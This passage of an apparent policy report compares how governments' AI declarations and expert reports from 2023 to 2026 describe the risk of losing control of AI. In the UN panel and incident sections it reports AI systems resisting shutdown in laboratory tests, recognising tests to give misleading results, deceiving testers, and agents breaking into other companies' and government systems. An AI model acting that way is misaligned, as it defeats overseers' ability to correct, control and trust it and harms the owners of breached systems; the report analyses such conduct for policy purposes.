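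Still, the science was limited. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website from the autumn of 2024, noted that AI research had no widely accepted method for long-term forecasting. Expert estimates of when AI would reach particular levels of performance could differ by decades or even centuries.

### The safety reports beside Paris and New Delhi

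The International AI Safety Report of 2025, by Bengio and others, came out on 29 January, one day before the date on the leaked Paris draft. It called loss of control hypothetical and reported broad agreement that the systems of the time weren't capable of it. Experts disagreed about the next several years, the report said. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because the result could be so severe. The report added that some experts took human extinction seriously as an outcome.

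A declaration could handle a contested danger in the same way. Governments could have written, "Some scientists believe that people may lose control of advanced AI, while others consider this implausible." That sentence would have been accurate in January 2025 however weak the evidence was, and no government would have had to take a side. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid a confident warning, but it doesn't explain why a text omits the subject.

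The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in early February 2026, found that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough for it to happen. It also found that experts were still divided about the future. Governments can't easily have overlooked the report, because many had nominated someone to its advisory panel. The New Delhi declaration, published later that month, does not contain the word "risk".

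The timing was tight, since India was already circulating a nearly final draft on 10 February. But ministers also heard the findings in person on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, when Bengio presented the report at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He acknowledged deep uncertainty and named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a major change since the previous edition.

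The safety reports may be plain partly because of who wrote them. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government gave Bengio, the chair, full editorial control of the first edition. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel dissented from the 2024 interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". A different chair might have produced a milder report from the same research.

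### The UN panel's first report

The UN scientific panel is a fairer comparison because it has 40 members from every region, including some from China, Russia and the United States. It also works under the same non-military limit as the General Assembly's AI resolutions. Its report was not soft, which suggests that neither limited scope nor diverse membership is enough to soften a text.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This wording is level 3. Two weeks earlier, the G7 leaders at Évian had referred to "potential risks". The panel's warning comes from a three-page executive summary, so the report's length doesn't explain the difference. Its first example of how this might happen was novices using AI for malicious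 purposes, from fraud to biotechnology.

On loss of control, the panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight could not adequately manage it. It gave several reasons:

- In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and could produce misleading results.
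- Developers were using AI to write much of their code, which could speed up progress and make later systems harder to control.

The panel also gave seven examples of questions it could not yet answer confidently, including AI's effect on jobs and how far AI helps non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technologies. Loss of control isn't among them, but the list is only illustrative, so the omission may mean little. Governments had named chemical and biological weapons in both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul ministerial statement, yet the panel still considers that danger poorly understood. This suggests that the strength of the evidence did not decide what governments were willing to name.

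The panel did less well at recording disagreement, although it describes this as part of its mandate. Its pages on the economy report forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It gave no comparable range of opinion on loss of control, so a minister who read only this report would not learn how sharply specialists disagree about that risk.

The table sets the main expert reports beside negotiated texts of similar date.

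| Negotiated text | Level | Expert report | What the experts wrote about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2024 | 1 | OECD report on future risks, November 2024 | Poor alignment methods are a priority risk |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 1 | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, September 2024 | Uncontrollable systems might one day justify a stronger institution |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 1 | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Hypothetical, and experts disagree widely |
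| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 0 | International AI Safety Report 2026, February 2026 | Early signs in current systems, and experts still disagree |
| G7 growth statement, June 2026 | 1 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | The risk is growing and reliable methods of control are lacking |

The experts described the risks more plainly than governments did in all five pairs of texts, and the gap is wider in 2026 than in 2024. The pairs are not independent, because Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 meeting saw the two reports converging on the same risks, which shared leadership may partly explain. Even so, 40 scientists reached what they called a "broad consensus" on a report containing the word "catastrophic", and the General Assembly has never agreed to that word in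 a resolution on AI.

### Experts hold back too

The UN panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The panel describes its report as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That distinction is hard to maintain, and the panel itself wrote that agentic AI "demands action".

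Climate science gives a reason to be wary of this kind of restraint. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues (2013) reviewed how earlier projections compared with what later happened. They found that scientists had underestimated several important features of global warming and overestimated them less often. They called this tendency erring "on the side of least drama".

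Brysse and colleagues give the West Antarctic ice sheet as one case. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left faster ice flow out of its numerical range for sea-level rise because models could not yet represent it well. The scientists said so openly, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have seen a smaller danger. Brysse and colleagues traced the tendency to scientific norms that favour restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate tone. A scientist who wrongly predicts something dramatic may suffer more for it than one who predicts too little.

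Politics could produce the same pattern. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line. No government approved the AI reports this way, so any excess caution in them would have to come mainly from the experts.

The finding applies only partly to AI. Climate scientists could compare their projections with readings from thermometers and tide gauges, but the AI reports contain few numerical forecasts of harm to check. Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, and experts have often predicted too little progress. The UN panel gives the example of AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had expected it. But underestimating capabilities doesn't necessarily mean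 that experts have also underestimated the harm AI will cause.

AI researchers also have incentives that climate scientists mostly lacked. Companies may benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, and some leading scientists have staked their reputations on warnings about extinction. Both incentives encourage more dramatic claims. It's unclear whether they outweigh the pressure towards caution in an expert report, so a mild report such as *Governing AI for Humanity* can't show on its own that the evidence was weak.

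### What negotiators have said

The people who drafted these texts have said little about them in public. Bouverot's remark comes closest, because she led the summit whose draft left catastrophe out and cited the evidence as her reason for dismissing it. But she was describing her own view of the risk, and she did not say that anyone had removed a sentence for being too speculative. The White House science adviser's dismissal of "so-called existential risk" in 2025 is similar. Ireland's dissent was about the tone of an expert report. None of these statements explains why a particular phrase was added to or removed from a negotiated text.

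Interviews give a little more insight into which aspects of AI diplomats think about. Before the Global Dialogue opened in July 2026, Kawamori interviewed the scientific panel's co-chairs and the two ambassadors who were to chair the Dialogue. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Estonia's ambassador spoke of AI as a possible "great equalizer", of misuse if it fell "into the wrong hands", and of developing countries' fear of being left behind. El Salvador's ambassador spoke of better public services and the AI divide. The ambassadors did not dispute Bengio's claim but talked about other subjects.

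Bengio's claim also shows how people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the wording. He was asking whether anyone could show that advanced AI is safe, while a sceptical minister is more likely to ask whether anyone can show that it will cause a catastrophe. For most of this period nobody could show either, so weak evidence supports silence only for someone who starts from the minister's question.

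### From arguments in 2023 to incidents in 2026

If governments were waiting for evidence, their wording should have become stronger as it arrived. The summit texts did the reverse.

In November 2023, the case that people could lose control of AI rested largely on arguments about how future systems might behave and on warnings from prominent scientists. The chairs at Bletchley recorded that current models posed no existential risk, but governments still wrote "catastrophic", the strongest word in any of the thirteen texts. The New Delhi declaration named no risk, although by then researchers had observed AI systems deceiving their testers and disobeying safety instructions in laboratories.

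Someone who thinks weak evidence explains the restraint could reply that ChatGPT's release alarmed ministers in 2023, but two years then passed without a catastrophe. An uneventful 2024 may have influenced busy officials more than a laboratory result did. It would have been reasonable for them to lower their estimate of the chance of a disaster within months, but those two years were much less informative about systems that nobody had yet built.

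Sceptics could also easily dismiss laboratory results, because researchers had designed the situations in which the models misbehaved. The incidents of 2026 weakened that objection. Between May and July, AI agents that were supposed to be taking part in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, the online AI platform Hugging Face, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

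The UN panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, could pursue that goal and ran somewhere that let it. He said the incident had combined all three conditions outside the laboratory.

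People did stop the agents, and the panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. The incident therefore strongly supports a level 2 sentence about AI evading human control, but a level 3 or 4 sentence would need further argument about future systems.

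Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) interpret the same events differently. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. They also question why it chose this case first and criticise its "structural opacity". Tucker and Dignum had already written in the title of a July article that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum served on the UN's advisory body in 2024.

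Their criticism has some merit, and the panel partly conceded it. The panel said that the immediate lesson of the incident was neglected cybersecurity, but that agents adopting goals of their own were the graver concern. Even if the critics are right, though, the governments' wording is no more accurate. A minister persuaded by Tucker and colleagues would want the text to say plainly that companies had tested dangerous systems carelessly and should be liable for the damage.

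Two joint texts from November 2026 show little sign of either reading. The G7 foreign ministers warned about criminals using AI, and the Russian draft at the UN, according to press accounts, focused on the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. Governments had then had the brief for only two months, which is a short time in diplomacy, particularly when delegations prefer wording they have already agreed on. The second session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test, because governments will have had the brief for eight months and should also have the panel's next annual report.

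## Can smaller groups of countries say what universal bodies cannot?

Governments that want firmer wording can write a text with whichever countries are willing, without waiting for the UN's next session. Diplomats call this working minilaterally. Two groups did so in the autumn of 2026, and both texts are firmer than anything the General Assembly has adopted on AI, mostly in what the governments asked for. Neither group repeated the word "catastrophic", which 28 countries had accepted at Bletchley.

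### Why leaving countries out helps

A smaller group contains fewer governments that might object, but how it gathers its members probably matters more than its size. In a consensus negotiation, a government that dislikes a sentence can get it removed. If the sponsors write the text first and then collect signatures, that government can only refuse to sign, so the sentence stays but the text has fewer signatories.

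Suppose, as in the veto model, that each of the UN's 193 members has a 5% chance of objecting to a phrase. Under strict consensus the phrase almost never survives, but if each country can choose whether to sign, it always survives and about 183 countries sign. Even if half the members objected, about 96 would still sign. Real lists of signatories are much shorter because many governments are never asked, or don't sign for reasons unrelated to the phrase.

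Sponsors still have a reason to soften a text, because they usually want particular leaders to sign it and will write something those leaders can accept. This softening happens in phone calls before publication, so it is even harder to trace than a change between two drafts.

A text by a small group also has less reach and legitimacy. A General Assembly resolution has the authority of nearly every state, including states that had doubts about it. Twenty governments can speak only for themselves, and the countries they left out may be those whose companies build the dangerous systems.

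### The call of September 2026

The clearest case is an appeal that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York. Støre had given his reasons the week before in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

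The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has fewer than 250 words. Reports differ on how many countries signed it. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) gives 21 in its headline, while *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, gives 22.

The published list has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, and two are Finnish, since Finland's prime minister signed as well as its president. At its launch the call therefore had the support of 20 countries and the Commission:

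- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore
- **The Middle East and Africa:** Bahrain, Kenya, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates
- **The Americas:** Canada

The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also counts 20 countries. The figure of 21 probably comes from subtracting the Commission and counting Finland twice. But another country could have joined overnight, because the call was open to new endorsements.

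Ten of the 20 signatories had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. None is in Latin America. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". At Bletchley, governments had written only of a "potential for" harm. The call also states as fact that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation. The leaders then reported a warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, which let them include the forecast without vouching for it.

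The call is at level 2. The leaders described how AI systems had bypassed safeguards and insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but did not say what would happen if it didn't. The call does not use the words "catastrophic", "extinction" or "loss of control". Only days earlier, Støre had talked about companies losing control of their products, so even a joint text he helped to launch is milder than what he said alone.

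The demands are stronger than the description of the danger. The leaders called for:

1. companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks
2. governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation
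3. UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds

The second demand pairs a warning about frontier AI with support for countries that can't test it, which the General Assembly's texts have not done. That pairing may have helped persuade Kenya and South Africa to sign. The third demand revives the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul and the French hosts dropped in Paris.

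"Mandatory" testing is also open to interpretation. It could mean a legal duty or, since the leaders asked companies to develop the protocols, a rule that a company sets for itself. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the measures as "binding", a word the leaders did not use. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating an institution.

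### France's text, with companies in the room

France did not join the September list, as Le Monde Informatique reported in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration. Six governments had signed it when the Prime Minister of Canada published it on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

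These governments promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular focus on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Negotiators had kept the phrase "loss of control" out of the earlier texts. This text is still level 2, because it doesn't say what losing control would lead to.

Nine companies also appear on the Dutch list, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models, "including during training and internal use". That goes further than the Seoul ministers' statement, which covered only commercially or publicly available models.

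The companies' promises have gaps. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything. The shutdown promise covers only model operations "within their control". That limit is fair to a developer whose model other people have downloaded, but it also excludes a model that has copied itself onto someone else's computers.

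Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and points to the absence of shared risk limits. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign either. Two leading American developers did, and so endorsed a joint text that uses the phrase "loss of control". A universal body of states has no comparable way to get a company's signature.

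### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has 15 members, fewer than signed the September call, so on size alone it should be able to write bolder texts. France, which held the presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

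The invited speakers were blunt. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei identified biological weapons and loss of control as the two main dangers. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered the July break-in, agreed that the incident showed a need for disclosure and common standards. But he objected to "fear-based" accounts of AI and to science-fiction imagery, and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would hold powerful AI.

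The governments agreed more about the risk than about how to respond to it. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. China's ambassador gave development and security equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first among the ways to reduce risk, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The American delegate rejected both a pause and global governance.

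The meeting was a briefing at which each speaker was responsible only for their own words, and the accounts of it describe no joint text. A joint text would have been hard to get, because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution and a statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members. France, the United States, China and Russia are all permanent members, so a sponsor can't leave out the government most likely to object, as Støre and Stubb could. Being able to choose a group's members seems to help more than keeping the group small.

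### Narrowing the subject instead of the group

Amodei suggested another approach to the Council: governments could begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would avoid the disputed subjects without excluding important countries.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva institute GCSP, makes the case in more detail. It argues that national policies increasingly recognise the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. The last is the most disputed. The commentary compares AI with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where it argues that governments took practical steps to reduce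 risk before building broader institutions.

The arrangement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 fits this approach, since it has only two parties and the Center on International Cooperation describes it as a narrow deal on AI incidents. In May, Bessent had announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The governments can easily agree to name terrorists as a danger, because neither has to admit that its own companies might be at fault. Incidents are harder to name because some will involve a company's own system misbehaving.

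A deal's scope depends on how it defines an incident. The GCSP commentary proposes a definition that includes stolen model weights (the files that make up a trained model), harmful autonomous cyberattacks, deception that gets past safety measures, and a "significant loss of control". It also suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. A deal using that definition would cover loss of control without requiring either government to take a position on catastrophe. If the definition covers only cyberattacks by criminals, the deal would do little to address AI acting on its own. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition for much the same reason.

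A deal between these two governments could affect the risk itself more than a strongly worded text from twenty others, because they have authority over most of the frontier AI companies. But other countries would have no say in it. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health database, has at least as much reason as China to hear about such incidents, and a two-party deal would give it no right to be told.

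### The Manchester Compact

The British government is trying to bring all the major powers into one text. It holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham set out four aims, which he calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
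- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it

Burnham described the danger much more sharply than the four guardrails do. He warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control" and called the moment when that becomes possible a "dangerous tipping point". The guardrails contain neither point. If the G20 adopted them as they stand, the text would be at level 1, or level 2 on a generous reading.

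The group includes the United States, China, India and Russia, and it works by consensus. Only five of its 19 member countries signed the September call at its launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the November declaration, which brings the total to eight. The United Kingdom will draft the text, which gives it some protection, but it also needs the other 11 countries to agree. The mild first version may mean that British officials have already worked out what they could get.

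That could also explain why Britain was not on the September list, since a government hoping to broker an agreement with Washington and Beijing may prefer not to join another country's coalition first. If so, its reasons had changed by November, when it signed the French text. The British AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may be a better guide to the intended content than the four guardrails are.

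### Small groups with other aims

Governments also form small groups for purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that want secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and presented it largely as a way to share AI more widely.

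The organisers of such groups have little reason to write about losing control of AI. A country joins a supply coalition because it has factories, minerals or money, regardless of its view on extinction risk. The same goes for the 35 governments, including the American one, that backed a "pro-growth approach" in June 2026. A small group lets its founders pursue their own priority with less interference, and for Norway and Finland that happened to be frontier risk.

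| Route | Who is in | Risk named | What it asks or promises | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Serious risks; systems that have got past safeguards | Mandatory testing, incident reports, a possible new institution | 2 |
| November declaration in Paris | 9 governments and 9 companies | Dangerous misuse; "loss of control" | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, early warning | 2 |
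| Security Council briefing | 15 Council members and invited experts | Speakers named catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Nothing jointly | No joint text |
| US–China arrangement | 2 countries | AI incidents | A narrow deal on incidents | Not scored |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | AI going wrong; bad actors | Human control, openness, independent checks | No agreed text yet |
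| Pax Silica | The United States and partners | Insecure supply chains | Cooperation on minerals, chips and computing | Not scored |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and prospective members | Unequal access to AI | Shared technology and cooperation | Not scored |

The two small-group texts that can be scored both rank one level above the General Assembly's resolutions and one level below the Bletchley Declaration. Small groups can therefore name catastrophic risk more explicitly than universal bodies do. But the larger group at Bletchley was more explicit than either small group in 2023, when a determined host chose the guests and the United States was willing to sign.

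### Words without frontier developers

The most serious objection to the September call is that its signatories aren't home to the companies it is about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but neither the US nor the British government signed it. The Hague Insider asked whether rules for frontier AI could ever work without the United States and China. A prime minister with no frontier developer at home also gives up very little by demanding mandatory tests, which may make it easier to word the demand firmly.

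One answer is that these governments still control access to their markets. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls that week but thought they fell well short. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of development, and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The Commission's signature is the most useful here, because the EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But the leaders did not use their best source of pressure, the threat of keeping companies out of their markets.

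Another proposal, from an Uppsala University memo (2026), is for mid-sized economies, or "bridge powers", to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build competitive models of their own. The memo argues that they must otherwise either adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind for good. Building their own models would give them something to bargain with, but it would also add a competitor to a race that many of their leaders consider too fast.

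The November declaration takes the most practical approach so far by having the companies sign as well. Its promises are loose, but the people who made them run some of the AI laboratories.

### Do clubs harden the blocs?

Groups of like-minded countries may also entrench divisions that a universal forum might have bridged. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that dialogue on AI had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Two months later, Ireland, Canada and Australia, which had all signed the September call, were among the countries that voted against Russia's own draft in a UN committee. That split was largely about procedure and the coalition didn't cause it, but its members could easily come to look like one side of it.

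The list is more mixed than that suggests. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS alongside Russia and China, and Kazakhstan is close to both. Such a coalition has a better chance of being heard at the UN than one made up only of NATO members. But it lacks most developing countries, and a government in Peru or Senegal could reasonably ask why it should accept wording it had no part in writing.

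Sponsors reply that they can leave the text open. Støre and Stubb did this, and the French declaration gained three governments within a day. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. Sponsors like late signatories because they extend a text's reach without reopening its wording, but those who join late complain that they can't change it. The French text may be a partial exception. The Dutch version includes "verification" in a list of urgent needs, and the earlier Canadian version does not. Either a new signatory asked for the word or somebody corrected an omission.

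Wording can also carry over from one text to the next. The November declaration cites the September call by name as groundwork for cooperation, so France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom gave the call some recognition without having signed it at the launch. All G7 members except Italy and the United States have now signed at least one of the two texts. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier AI safety will be the main focus when Norway chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, covers AI security and international governance, and links Norway, a sponsor of the call, with the United Kingdom, the next host of the G20.

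Most of this is still an exchange between one especially active government and its partners. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call, including Germany and Australia, were not on the November list a day after its launch. A delegate who wants "loss of control" in a General Assembly resolution can now point to nine governments that have accepted the phrase, but the other 184 UN members have not endorsed the text that contains it.

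## Does the wording of a nonbinding text change national policy?

Lawmakers copy from nonbinding texts on AI, but they mostly copy definitions and lists, and seldom the warnings. Governments also set up institutions and companies published safety documents around the time of the summits, though some had started earlier. No law or budget clearly traces back to the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration.

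### How words without legal force could matter

Lawyers often call nonbinding texts "soft law". Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat hardness as a matter of degree that depends on how far a text obliges states, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it. Governments find softer arrangements easier to agree on and give up less freedom under them. They can also learn about a problem before committing, and sometimes harden the text later.

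The OECD's definition of an AI system is not binding, but it is precise enough for a drafter to copy into a statute. An official who wanted to act on the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm, however, would first have to decide how much harm counts, which models to cover and what to ask of their developers.

A nonbinding text could affect national policy by several routes:

- Lawmakers copy its wording into a statute.
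- Governments create an institution that the text mentions or promises.
- Campaigners and opposition politicians quote a promise back at whoever made it.
- Companies make promises alongside the text, and a legislature later makes them compulsory.

Studies of other subjects show that nonbinding texts can change what governments do. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects 14 case studies and finds that nonbinding commitments sometimes worked better than treaties, partly because governments were willing to be clearer and more ambitious in them. In one example, North Sea ministers set numerical targets for cutting pollution and met again to review progress.

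Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied the Financial Action Task Force, whose recommendations are also nonbinding. The task force publicly lists countries that fall short of them. Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster than others, and she attributes much of this to banks, which treat listed countries as riskier to do business with. The AI declarations contain no numerical targets for governments, and nobody publishes a list of governments that ignore them.

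### The OECD definition

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI with a list of programming techniques. The final Act uses the OECD's definition instead. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for American lawmakers, traces the OECD wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a risk management framework from the US standards agency, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It also traces the revised version into Colorado's AI Act.

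The wording is good evidence of copying. The OECD's revised definition of AI, adopted on 8 November 2023 according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has almost the same sentence, including "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen both phrases independently.

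The EU's lawmakers also wrote in recital 12 of the AI Act that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. The wording appears in *AI Act*, a guide to the law by the German data-protection adviser Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden.

But influence ran in both directions. The OECD says its members hurried the new definition through before finishing a wider review, partly to align it with rule-making in the EU and Japan. They also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly to match other international processes. Most EU governments belong to the OECD, so largely the same governments were adjusting two texts to each other.

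The definition names no risk, which probably helped it spread. Executive orders from both the Biden and Trump administrations use the version in the 2020 act, although the two presidents wanted very different things from AI policy. Adams and colleagues found the same repetition across laws with different goals, and legislative staff described much the same pattern in interviews. A nonbinding text can therefore shape law without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous, and this one did so on three continents if Japan's alignment is counted.

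### Risk wording in the AI Act

There is one good case of risk wording entering binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". Recital 110 explains what those risks include. It refers to what "international approaches have so far identified" and then repeats phrases from two negotiated texts.

| Phrase in recital 110 | Where governments had used it |
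|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
| Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
| A chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city" | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |

The Bletchley phrase is especially easy to trace because the leaked draft of 16 October worded the point differently. The final phrase was therefore about two weeks old at most when governments published it, and EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act that December. The Hiroshima phrases have a longer history. In July 2023, American companies made promises to the White House that already mentioned models that "self-replicate". The G7 drew on those promises, and the idea then passed into the Act.

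A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself. The European Parliament had proposed rules for these models months before Bletchley, so the duties did not originate at the summit. The summit's wording probably helped settle what developers should look for when they assess systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, later used the plainer term "loss of control" for one of the four risks that its signatories must assess.

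The softening at Bletchley also carried over into EU law. Without it, EU lawmakers might have copied the October draft's wording about systems that "reduce human control". They left out the word "catastrophic" too, although it was in the Bletchley declaration.

Even specialists can easily miss the milder phrase. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden look for rules on extinction risk and write that the Act does not address an AI system escaping human control, though they credit it with requiring a way to deactivate certain systems safely. Recital 110 does refer to escape from control, but only in the indirect wording from Bletchley.

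### Safety institutes

National AI safety institutes are the most visible product of the summit period. Kraus notes that the British one began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in early 2023. That was months before the Bletchley Declaration. The United States launched its institute in the month of the summit, and President Biden had signed an order on AI safety two days before the summit opened. Neither decision can have resulted from the declaration's wording. The date of the summit may have sped up both decisions, because governments like to have something to announce at a summit.

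Japan, Canada and South Korea announced their institutes later, so the Bletchley Declaration may have had more influence on them. By autumn 2024, nine countries and the EU had formed an international network of institutes. All nine countries had endorsed the declaration, but so had 19 others that weren't in the network.

The two Seoul texts allow a rough comparison of wording. The leaders' declaration was milder than the ministers' statement, yet eight of the ten countries behind it joined the network, compared with nine of the 27 behind the ministers' statement. The leaders' declaration also came with an annex on safety science, and the ten countries were mostly rich allies of the United States that could afford to staff an institute. Money and a specific plan explain the difference better than the wording does.

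The institutes have outlasted the enthusiasm of 2023. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, under its new name, added three more companies in 2026. The British institute, also renamed, said publicly that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. That moved it closer to severe risks while the summit texts were moving away from them.

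### What companies published

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. A safety framework sets out how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published one in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. The timing suggests that the promise probably influenced them.

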